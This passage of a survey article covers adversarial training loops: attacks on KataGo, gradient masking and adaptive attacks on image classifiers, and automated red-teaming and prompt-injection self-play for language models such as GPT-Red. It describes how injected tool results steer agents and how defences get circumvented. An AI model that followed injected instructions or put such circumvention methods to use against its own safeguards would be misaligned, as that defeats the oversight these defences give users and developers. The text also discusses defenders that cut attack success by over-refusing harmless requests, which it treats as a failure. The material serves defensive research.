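| Ninth defender, 65,536 | Ninth | 42% | 1,005 | 7,337 | 26% |
| Ninth defender, 512 | Atari | 81% | 1,237 | 1,401 | 5% |
| Ninth defender, 512 | Stalling | 91% | 211 | 2,434 | 9% |
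| Vision transformer, 65,536 | Retrained original | 78% | 409 | 2,632 | 467% |

Someone who already has the original attacker needs only 211 more GPU-days to beat the ninth defender in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, which is less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train that defender. The percentages also depend on how much compute the defender's training took. The vision transformer's figure is 467 per cent, but its own training took only 563 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues put the share for the original attack at 14 per cent because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute.

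Each measurement is an upper bound on the training compute an attacker needs at that win rate and search level. Training-compute robustness is the least compute that any successful attack requires, and nobody can try every way of training an attacker. A successful run that used 1,000 GPU-days proves that 1,000 are enough, but another method may need fewer.

The results for the December 2023 network show how such a bound can fall. The continuous attacker and the big attacker both started from the same earlier attacker. The continuous attacker needed 1,098 GPU-days of new training and won 27 per cent of games against this network at 65,536 visits. The big attacker needed only 293 GPU-days and won 35 per cent, even though it had trained against a later network.

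Hardening may still have increased the computation needed for an attack. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the researchers' work, reports that new attacks took more computation than attacks on undefended KataGo. This depends on the search level. At 256 visits, the atari attacker learned to exploit the ninth defender sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit undefended KataGo. With much more search, the ninth defender was harder to beat.

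Training the attackers in the nine-round loop took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, so that a defender can train against many more of them.

Measuring an attack by the computing it requires also leaves out what people can learn from published games. Kellin Pelrine, a researcher on the project and a Go expert, studied the big attacker's games and copied its strategy without computer help. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

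## Has the contest between image classifiers and adversarial examples settled?

The Go experiments followed one family of programs for a few years, while researchers have been attacking and defending image classifiers since at least 2013. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an image that lies within a small distance of the original and for which the classifier's answer differs from the true label.

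The threat model must define what counts as a small distance. Under the most common choice, the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change each colour value in the image by up to ε. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, consists of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. Researchers usually set ε to 8 on that scale, a change that people barely notice.

### The min-max objective

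Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

θ is the network's weights, *x* an image, *y* its true label, *L* the loss, *S* the set of allowed changes and E the average over images. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed change to each image. The outer minimum is the lowest average of these losses that any choice of weights can achieve. If that average is almost zero, allowed attacks almost never succeed. But it may be well above zero, just as the best defence in the jailbreak table still failed 30 per cent of the time.

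This attacker starts afresh on every batch of images, against the defender's current weights. If it always found the true maximum of the loss, the defender would be minimising one fixed function. In the *xy* game with *y* between −1 and 1, an exact reply from the attacker turns the defender's loss into |*x*|. Gradient steps of size η then bring *x* to within η of zero and keep it there.

For a large network, nobody can compute the exact maximum by checking every option. The allowed changes to one CIFAR-10 image form a cube in 3,072 dimensions, and the corners alone number about 10^925. Attackers therefore follow the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step,

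*x* + ε · sign(∇*L*),

which moves every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss at the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls back any colour value that has moved by more than ε. It usually starts from a random point inside the cube.

PGD can still stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found many separate maxima with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist.

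Their own CIFAR-10 classifier shows how much the choice of attack matters. It correctly labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images, but only 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under the 7-step PGD used in training, and 45.8 per cent under 20-step PGD. Accuracy measured under a given attack, or robust accuracy, is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

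The approximation also affects training. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, the defender can use the gradient at an exact inner maximum to lower the worst-case loss. Neural networks violate the theorem's smoothness condition, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Still, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training, with no sign of the circling seen in GANs.

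### Single-step training and gradient masking

Training against PGD takes a lot of computation because each attack step requires another gradient. Early adversarial training used FGSM instead, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM with a large ε resisted FGSM but had no robustness to PGD.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network can reach a low loss on FGSM examples either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface near each image so that the gradient points toward a harmless perturbation. Suppose an attacker can shift an image along one direction by anything from −8 to 8. The loss is 0.2 at −8 and 5 at +8, but a tiny bump at the original image makes the loss slope upwards toward −8. FGSM follows that slope to −8, where the loss is only 0.2. The training loss is therefore low, although the image at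 +8 still fools the network.

This is gradient masking, in which the defender learns to defeat the attacker's search but the harmful inputs remain. In the example, an attacker who first takes a small random step past the bump will find the slope that leads to +8.

Tramèr and colleagues found the same effect in a large ImageNet classifier trained against a single-step attack. The classifier made errors on 26.6 per cent of images when the attacks were built from its own gradients, and on 36.3 per cent when they were built from a different, undefended network. An attacker who can read a network's weights should do at least as well as one who can't. Training had weakened the attack itself, so examples built from the defended classifier were also worse at fooling other networks than examples built from undefended ones.

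Random starts seemed to solve the problem. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained the same CIFAR-10 network in several ways and tested each version with 50-step PGD.

| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
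| FGSM from a random start, step size 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step size 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Raising the step size from 10 to 16 removed all the robustness. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. It does not show up in accuracy on unattacked images, where the two networks with no robustness score about as well as the others or better.

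The collapse is also sudden. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a plain FGSM classifier, and its accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent within one epoch. More frequent checkpoints showed that most of the fall took about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, robust accuracy dropped from 44 to 11 per cent while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. Testing with a 3-step attack would not have revealed the collapse, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86 per cent.

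Pan also measured the loss along a straight line in weight space from a robust network to the collapsed one. The training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its usual level, while robust accuracy fell by about 70 per cent or more. Training therefore has almost no gradient to move the network back towards the robust weights.

The robust network at the start of that line was a running average of the weights from recent training steps, and its robust accuracy stayed at 44 to 46 per cent throughout the collapse. This average is a single network, unlike the mixture of past models that was optimal in the jailbreak table. Pan's remedy resets the weights to the average whenever accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images drops too far. With a modified training method, half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it. The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the average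 eventually drifts too. It also requires a stronger attack than the one used in training, because accuracy under the training attack does not reveal the collapse.

### Thirteen out of thirteen

Some researchers built masking into their defences, often without realising it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defences were robust against attackers who could read the network's weights. Seven of the defences relied on what the team calls obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of those completely and the seventh partially, while staying within each paper's threat model.

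The attacks were often simple. Several defences cleaned the image before classifying it, and the cleaning step had no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can run the defence normally, then treat the cleaning step as if it had changed nothing when computing the gradient. Against defences that transform the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random transformations.

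Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack.
- An attacker without access to the weights does better than one with access.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- An attack fails on some images even when it may change them without limit.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' classifier kept 47 per cent accuracy against the new attacks.

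Researchers then improved their tests. By 2020 they evaluated nearly all new defences against attacks tailored to them, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They chose the defences to illustrate a variety of ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail in general, but they did not drop any that resisted.

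Several of the thirteen papers combined a new idea with adversarial training. Many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training could not reliably find adversarial examples against the modified network.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis showed over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. They also tested whether AI agents could break defences. The best agent broke 21 per cent of 51 real implementations, although Tramèr and colleagues had argued in 2020 that tailored attacks could not be automated. Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so that percentage is probably out of date. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) found that attackers who adapt also get past defences that monitor for suspicious sequences of queries, so those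 defences must adapt too.

Researchers kept proposing new defences with new flaws rather than returning to earlier strategies, so this history only resembles a cycle. Attackers found the flaws by adjusting known methods. Accuracy under attack has barely changed, meanwhile, for PGD-based adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8 per cent in 2017, and the current figure for their classifier is 44.04 per cent.

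### Robust accuracy in 2026

That figure comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks. If someone finds a more damaging attack on a model, the leaderboard lists the lower accuracy as well. The table gives the lowest known accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
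| Mądry and colleagues, published 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best model from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best model overall, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024) and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Without an attack, it is only about one percentage point less accurate than an ordinarily trained model, a much smaller gap than in 2018. But an attacker can turn a correct answer into a wrong one on about one test image in five. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* also fits scaling laws, which predict performance from the resources used in training. They suggest that with current techniques, accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent even with unlimited computation.

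On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best model on RobustBench scores 75.22 per cent without attack and 42.66 per cent under attack.

Progress has slowed on CIFAR-10. The record rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020 and by about 8 between 2020 and 2024. The 2024 model still leads in 2026. Fewer submissions may explain part of the slowdown.

AutoAttack scores are more reliable for some kinds of model than others. For ordinary networks with adversarial training, stronger attacks have usually lowered the score by a few hundredths of a percentage point, if at all. Models with unusual components have lost more. One that adds a filtering step called MeanSparse to the leading model scored 75.28 per cent, which would have been the record, until an attack that approximates the step's gradient lowered it to 73.10. Another defence fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent, and one that keeps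 only the largest signals in each layer fell from 18.50 to 7.40. All these scores are upper bounds on robustness, since only a proof can rule out a better attack.

The contest has nearly settled for this one threat model, in which attackers obey the ℓ∞ limit. The winning method has hardly changed since 2017, new attacks reduce its robust accuracy only slightly, and that accuracy rises slowly with more data and computation.

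### When new kinds of attack arrive

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied a defender who learns about new kinds of attack one at a time. They first trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change to an image. They then introduced StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly to new positions, followed by the usual ℓ∞ attack, which limits the change to each colour value, and finally ReColor, which alters the image's colours.

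Each time a new attack arrived, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier for ten epochs. One version trained only on the newest attack. Another used replay, which meant training on the most damaging known attack for each image. The table shows the percentage of images that the classifier labelled correctly under every attack in the set.

| Newest attack | Newest only: known attacks | Newest only: all four | Replay: known attacks | Replay: all four |
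|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (initial training) | 69.7 | 1.2 | 69.7 | 1.2 |
| StAdv | 41.1 | 5.9 | 51.3 | 12.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 8.0 | 7.7 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| ReColor | 2.5 | 2.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

Without replay, the classifier's accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5 per cent just after it trained on that attack to 11.2 per cent after the ℓ∞ stage and 3.9 per cent after the ReColor stage. In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) found that a different type of network, trained on three other attacks, also gradually lost resistance to the earlier ones as training continued.

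Replay fixes this, keeping accuracy under StAdv between 56 and 59 per cent through all the later stages. The whole sequence with replay took about 27 hours of training and ended at 36.0 per cent accuracy on all four attacks, while training from scratch on all four at once took 61 hours and reached 37.4 per cent.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to avoid storing old images. They add small trainable modules to a frozen network, give each attack its own way of combining them, and train a second network to choose the combination for each image. On ImageNet, after training on five attacks, this raised accuracy under FGSM from 48.2 to 68.6 per cent. But accuracy under AutoAttack was almost the same, at 68.5 per cent, which is only two points below accuracy without an attack. AutoAttack should do far more damage than FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, so these tests may have been too weak.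 A convincing evaluation would also attack the network that chooses the combination.

Forgetting is easy to confuse with never having learned to resist an attack, which replay does not fix. Before the StAdv stage, the classifier with replay labelled 28.4 per cent of images correctly under ℓ∞, an attack it had not yet trained on. After that stage, it labelled 51.3 per cent correctly under both known attacks, but only 12.5 per cent under ℓ∞. Learning to resist StAdv had made the classifier more vulnerable to ℓ∞, and replay could not prevent this because the stored attacks did not include ℓ∞.

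The Go defender after nine rounds was in the same position: it still beat its old attackers but remained vulnerable to new ones.

Some protection carries over to new attacks. The classifier with replay scored 65.7 per cent under the ReColor attack before training on it, and that training added less than four points. How much carries over depends on the pair of attacks, and the developer can't measure it for an attack that nobody has invented.

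Dai and colleagues tried to increase this carry-over by penalising how far an attack can move the network's output scores. They prove that the sum of these movements for two attacks limits the difference between the classifier's losses under them, apart from a sampling error. A classifier trained only against ℓ2 attacks scored 48.2 per cent under StAdv with the penalty and 2.1 per cent without it. Its accuracy under all four attacks rose from 1.2 to 31.3 per cent. However, the bound does not establish in advance how far an unknown attack can move the outputs, and the gains shrank as the set of attacks grew. Dai and colleagues also trained classifiers against a single attack, with this penalty or similar ones, and tested them against twelve. The best classifier labelled 8.4 per cent of images correctly under all twelve.

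## What do attacker-defender loops for language models show?

Researchers can limit an image attacker to tiny changes in colour, but text has no comparable measure of a small change. Much recent work on language models concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker places material where a model will read it and tries to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The material may arrive in a chat message or in something the model fetches during a task, such as an email or a web page.

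### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI published *GPT-Red* in July 2026. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, started from the weights of GPT-5.5. OpenAI spent about as much computation on training it as on the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Each round of the self-play loop works as follows:

1. The system draws a task, such as answering a question by searching the web, and picks one defender from a varied collection.
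2. It chooses a place where the attacker may write, usually the result of a single tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as obtaining private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it in light of the result, and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks give the attacker no reward if the attack breaks the rules.
5. The defender carries on with its task with the final attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.
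6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In the threat model, the attacker can change one tool result or a few unprotected files. It can query the defender a limited number of times and sometimes sees the full record of what the defender did, but it never reads the defender's weights.

The game is usually not zero-sum, because a defender that ignores the attack but fails its task loses reward without the attacker gaining any. The two sides therefore no longer share a single minimax value. An advantage of requiring the defender to finish its task is that it cannot do well by refusing everything, although it could in the idealised game of the Self-RedTeam theorem.

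### Patches, new strategies and cross-tests

OpenAI studied the loop's dynamics in smaller, controlled runs. The defender, a small GPT-5 model, had to follow high-priority instructions while the attacker wrote a lower-priority message. The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to stop the current strategy, and recovered when the attacker found a new one. Simple attacks appeared early, and some stronger, more complex ones emerged only late in training.

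That curve alone does not show progress, because the cycle of three jailbreaks and three defences in the table would produce the same dips and recoveries for ever. But OpenAI also measured the defender on held-out tests, where its resistance rose almost steadily.

In a more informative test, OpenAI played saved attackers against earlier and later defenders, and found that later attackers were almost uniformly better at breaking all of them. In a cycle, the ranking of the attackers would depend on the defender, because the attack that beats defence R is not the one that beats defence C. These runs therefore look much more like endless drift than recurring strategies. But every attacker came from the same run, so the test could not reveal an attack that all of them had missed.

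OpenAI also trained defenders against attackers that did not learn, including some that could query the defender and revise their attacks. The defender that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

The variety of defenders also affects which attacks the attacker learns. In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against others. With many defenders, each robust to different attacks, the attacker had to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In one experiment, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks found against each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them.

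Liu and colleagues measured the same narrowing in Self-RedTeam. When only the attacker learned, 86.3 per cent of its attacks relied on a single tactic, compared with at most 30 per cent for any tactic when both sides learned.

Training the defender too does not always prevent this. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained an attacker and a defender in alternation, and the attacks still collapsed onto a few ways of framing a request. They tried two methods for keeping the attacks varied. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept the wording varied but left the dominant strategy unchanged. A stable attack success rate may therefore mean that the attacker has stopped exploring.

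### What GPT-5.6 resisted

GPT-Red trained against defenders up to GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.6 was not among them. OpenAI used the finished attacker to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, then used it again in most of the tests. The table separates the tests by who wrote the attacks.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacks, held-out datasets and the held-out domain of agentic coding | GPT-Red | More than 50% resisted, up to 89% |
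| New attacks in scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition | GPT-Red, with query access to GPT-5.6 | Under 4% succeeded |
| Replayed attacks from the same competition | People | 100% resisted, after correction of one grading error |
| Hardest categories of direct injection | GPT-Red | 95.9% resisted in one category, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Tensor Trust, a set of direct injections from an online game | People | Better than GPT-5.1 |

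The first two rows differ so much partly because of how OpenAI chose the attacks. It ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. This is a demanding test of whether resistance extends to harder attacks, but a weaker test of whether it extends to different ones, because GPT-Red wrote both halves. The held-out datasets and the coding domain add new tasks, but GPT-Red wrote those attacks as well.

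The attacks by people came from an independent source, but the competitors had written them against earlier models and could not revise them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. The only attacker that could adapt had also supplied the training data. None of the tests used an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself.

In the Go experiments, the ninth defender beat all its old attackers but remained vulnerable to a new one trained against it. GPT-Red could revise its prompts after querying GPT-5.6, but it was trained against older models. The results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, but they don't show how it would fare against a successor trained against GPT-5.6.

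The 4 per cent figure is an average over attempts. How much an attacker would gain by retrying depends on whether the failures are concentrated in a few scenarios or spread evenly across all of them.

An earlier model from Anthropic fell between these two cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rates would have been about 38 and 99 per cent.

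Some features of OpenAI's tests make GPT-5.6 look worse than it would in use. The competition scenarios left out the safeguards a product would have, and some tests contain ambiguous or mislabelled cases that keep any model from a perfect score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often through tools and external content than directly through chat.

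### Does the attacker need to move?

Three smaller studies allow a closer look at the loop because each trained a similar defender with and without a learning attacker. Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both roles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGame, which trains two separate models at the same time. MAGIC, by Wen and colleagues, also uses separate models but updates them in turn.

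The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak, a fixed set of adversarial prompts. For Self-RedTeam, "frozen" means a fixed set of attacks, while for the other two it means an attacker that does not learn to attack better.

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Defender | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Before training | 74.2% | 69.6% | 70.1% |
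| After training, frozen attacker | 50.5% | 16.6% | 12.7% |
| After training, moving attacker | 37.2% | 8.5% | 19.8% |

Training against an attacker that changed during training helped in the first two studies. Liu and colleagues also found that a defender trained on fixed attacks soon scored almost perfectly on those attacks but did worse on outside tests than one trained by self-play. A developer choosing between the two by training curves alone would therefore have picked the worse model.

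In MAGIC, training against the frozen attacker gave the lower attack success rate, but the defender also refused more. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, that defender complied with 81.2 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent after training against a moving attacker. Wen and colleagues also trained a defender on plain harmful requests with no attacker. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was also 12.7 per cent, but it complied with only 49.6 per cent of the harmless prompts in the same collection. A defender can easily lower the attack success rate by refusing more, so the rate means little without a measure of helpfulness. AdvGame also reports a loss of helpfulness in a different defender, Llama-3.1-8B, whose compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent.

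Other design choices in AdvGame mattered more than the moving attacker. The method uses a judge model to pick the better of two responses. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each response separately instead, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent.

AdvGame also generates its training examples with a running average of each model's recent weights. Without this averaging, attack success rose to 49.5 per cent. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model trained on its own latest output may overfit to recent changes, which makes training unstable. A running average of weights also steadied training in the image classifiers that Pan studied.

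The benefit of separate weights is harder to isolate. On Qwen2.5-7B, Paulus and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 41.1 per cent for Self-RedTeam and 8.5 per cent for AdvGame, but the methods differ in several ways. The closest comparison to Self-RedTeam is a version of AdvGame that they built to learn from scores, as Self-RedTeam does, which reached 22.3 per cent. This version still differs from Self-RedTeam in two ways, because it has separate weights and gives the attacker a reward that is not simply the opposite of the defender's.

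Small differences between these studies deserve little weight. Paulus and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 69.6 per cent on WildJailbreak for Qwen2.5-7B before any adversarial training, while Liu and colleagues, using a different judge, measured 86.4 per cent for the same model. Results also vary between runs. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds, the rate on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The standard deviation was 16.9 points when they started from an attacker with no prior training. Gaps of seven or eight points, like those in AdvGame and MAGIC, could be partly due to chance if each figure comes from a single run.

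A stronger attacker may help the defender more reliably than one that keeps changing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one cut the attack success rate against the defender on WildJailbreak from 31.7 to 21.2 per cent. When both sides started untrained, the defender soon dominated, because stopping weak attacks is easier than finding new ones.

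### Tests with adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers have beaten most published defences for language models, and *GPT-Red* cites it as a reason for training attackers at scale. The comparisons above between frozen and moving attackers all used fixed prompts. The finished defenders also faced three established attack programs that adapt to their target. PAIR and TAP write readable prompts, while GCG uses the defender's weights and need not produce readable text. The table gives their success rates, in per cent, against Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests from HarmBench.

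| Tested by | Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | Original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| | AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |
| Wen and colleagues | Original | 44.4 | 63.8 | 43.9 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 31.9 | 40.0 | 22.5 |
| | MAGIC | 25.3 | 35.6 | 11.3 |

All three methods lowered every rate, so their training did more than teach the defenders to recognise particular prompts. AdvGame trained only against attacks written in readable text. It did much better than Self-RedTeam against the two programs that write such attacks, but slightly worse against GCG.

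MAGIC was much more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than to fixed prompts. HarmBench's fixed adversarial prompts succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time, but PAIR succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time, and the most successful program Wen and colleagues tried reached 54.7 per cent. In multi-turn conversations, attackers eventually succeeded on 85.4 per cent of requests, compared with 94.9 per cent before training.

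Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC's attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved early on, but the defender adapted quickly, and successful attacks became increasingly hard to find. Wen and colleagues conclude that the game gradually reached an equilibrium. However, an outside program could still succeed on more than half of its requests, so the two models had probably reached only a local equilibrium.

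### Eight generations of robot attacks

Reversals are easiest to see in a small study, *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), in which coding agents wrote programs to disrupt or protect simulated robots. In each generation, one defence program faced five attack programs separately. The agents then revised their programs using the results and the opponent's tested code, while the language models' weights stayed fixed.

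In one case study, a car had to drive 60 metres along an empty road:

| Generation | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | All five matches ended in a timeout. |
| 3 | The defender dealt with an effect that several attacks had in common, and the car reached its goal in all five matches. |
| 4 | One attacker exploited a rule in the new defence, and the car crashed. |
| 6 | Another attacker forced a timeout. |
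| 8 | The defender had recovered from the attack that caused the timeout. |

Over all eight generations, the car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches, timed out in 16 and crashed in 6. A developer who stopped after generation 3 would have seen a perfect score, but the defence failed one generation later.

In the second case study, a humanoid robot had to walk three metres. Benaharon and colleagues first tested each attack without any defence, which shows how much the defender contributed. Of 40 attacks, 30 disrupted the undefended robot. The researchers then ran each of those 30 three times against the current defence, and the robot reached its goal in only 11 of the 90 trials. The defence program caused no failures when it ran without an attack.

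Each case study followed only one sequence of programs, and the car met each attack once per generation, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. The formal matches also paired attacks only with the defence from the same generation, so they cannot show whether the loop was cycling, with old attacks working again on later defences, or drifting towards new ones. Benaharon and colleagues recommend testing against past opponents in future, as OpenAI's cross-tests did for GPT-Red.

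### From one release to the next

OpenAI's production models form a slower loop, in which each new model trains on attacks from the latest attacker. OpenAI has used precursors of GPT-Red in this way since GPT-5.2. In the competition scenarios, robustness rose with every release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. The finished GPT-Red attacked all of these models, which makes their results comparable, but GPT-5.6 had an advantage because it was the only one that had trained on that attacker's output.

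Anthropic's models have improved too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. TechFeed reports that this benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios and replaced an older one on which Claude models had almost no room left to improve. Telling the models apart therefore required a new set of attacks.

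These figures come from finished models, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from adversarial training. They also depend heavily on the attacker. In Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5 per cent of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that when an adaptive attacker targeted the model in a coding environment, 7.03 per cent of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09 per cent with additional safeguards. The tasks also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

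For the same reason, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

Robustness also does not always rise from one release to the next. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that resistance to automated jailbreaks improved from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5, then fell with the point release Fable 5.1, although a newer attacking model in the last round may explain part of the drop.

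## What does the average over a cycling run guarantee?

A defender can get worse from one round to the next, so the latest checkpoint may be a poor one to deploy. In the table of three jailbreaks, each model from the run was easy to beat, but an even mixture of all of them was optimal. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) proved more generally that in zero-sum games, if the defender has low regret and the attacker plays a best response in every round, the mixture of all past defenders is close to optimal, even if play never settles.

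### The proof

In round *t*, the defender picks a strategy *P*ₜ, which may itself be a random choice among several models. The attacker answers with *a*ₜ, the most damaging attack against *P*ₜ. Let *v* be the minimax value and *R* the defender's average regret per round. After the run, the developer deploys the mixture, which answers each request with the strategy from a randomly chosen round.

1. Take any attack *a*. The mixture's expected loss to *a* is the average of what each round's defender would lose to *a*.
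2. In every round, *a*ₜ did at least as much damage as *a* would have done. So the mixture loses no more to *a* than the defender lost on average during the run.
3. By the definition of regret, that average loss is *R* more than the average loss of the best single strategy in hindsight.
4. An optimal strategy would have lost at most *v* in every round. The best strategy in hindsight does at least as well over the whole run, so its average loss is also at most *v*.

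The mixture therefore loses at most *v* + *R* to any attack. No step in the proof involves comparing one round's strategy with the next, so the bound also holds for a run that cycles.

A defender can keep its regret low with multiplicative weights. It starts with the same weight on every strategy, shrinks each weight after every round according to how much that strategy would have lost, and picks strategies with probability proportional to their weights. With *N* strategies, *T* rounds and losses between 0 and 1, *R* is at most √(ln *N* / (2*T*)) if the defender shrinks the weights at the right rate for *T*.

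With 1,000 strategies and 10,000 rounds, this bound is √(6.91 / 20,000), or about 0.019. If the minimax value is 0.30, no attack succeeds against the mixture more than about 32 per cent of the time. Freund and Schapire's original bound for the same method is about twice as large, at 0.038. A million strategies would raise the bound only to 0.026, but halving it takes four times as many rounds.

*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains why no method can do much better against an arbitrary opponent. If coin flips decide the rewards, every learner's total reward is zero on average, but the luckiest of *N* options will have a total of roughly √(*T* ln *N*). Two learners that play each other can do better. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite methods for zero-sum games whose average regret falls almost as fast as 1/*T*.

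### A rock-paper-scissors run with no regret

Suppose the defender's loss is 1 for a defeat, ½ for a draw and 0 for a win, so the minimax value is ½. The two sides take turns switching to a best response, and all phases last equally long.

| Phase | Defender | Attacker | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Scissors | 0 |
| 2 | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 0 |
| 4 | Scissors | Rock | 1 |
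| 5 | Paper | Rock | 0 |
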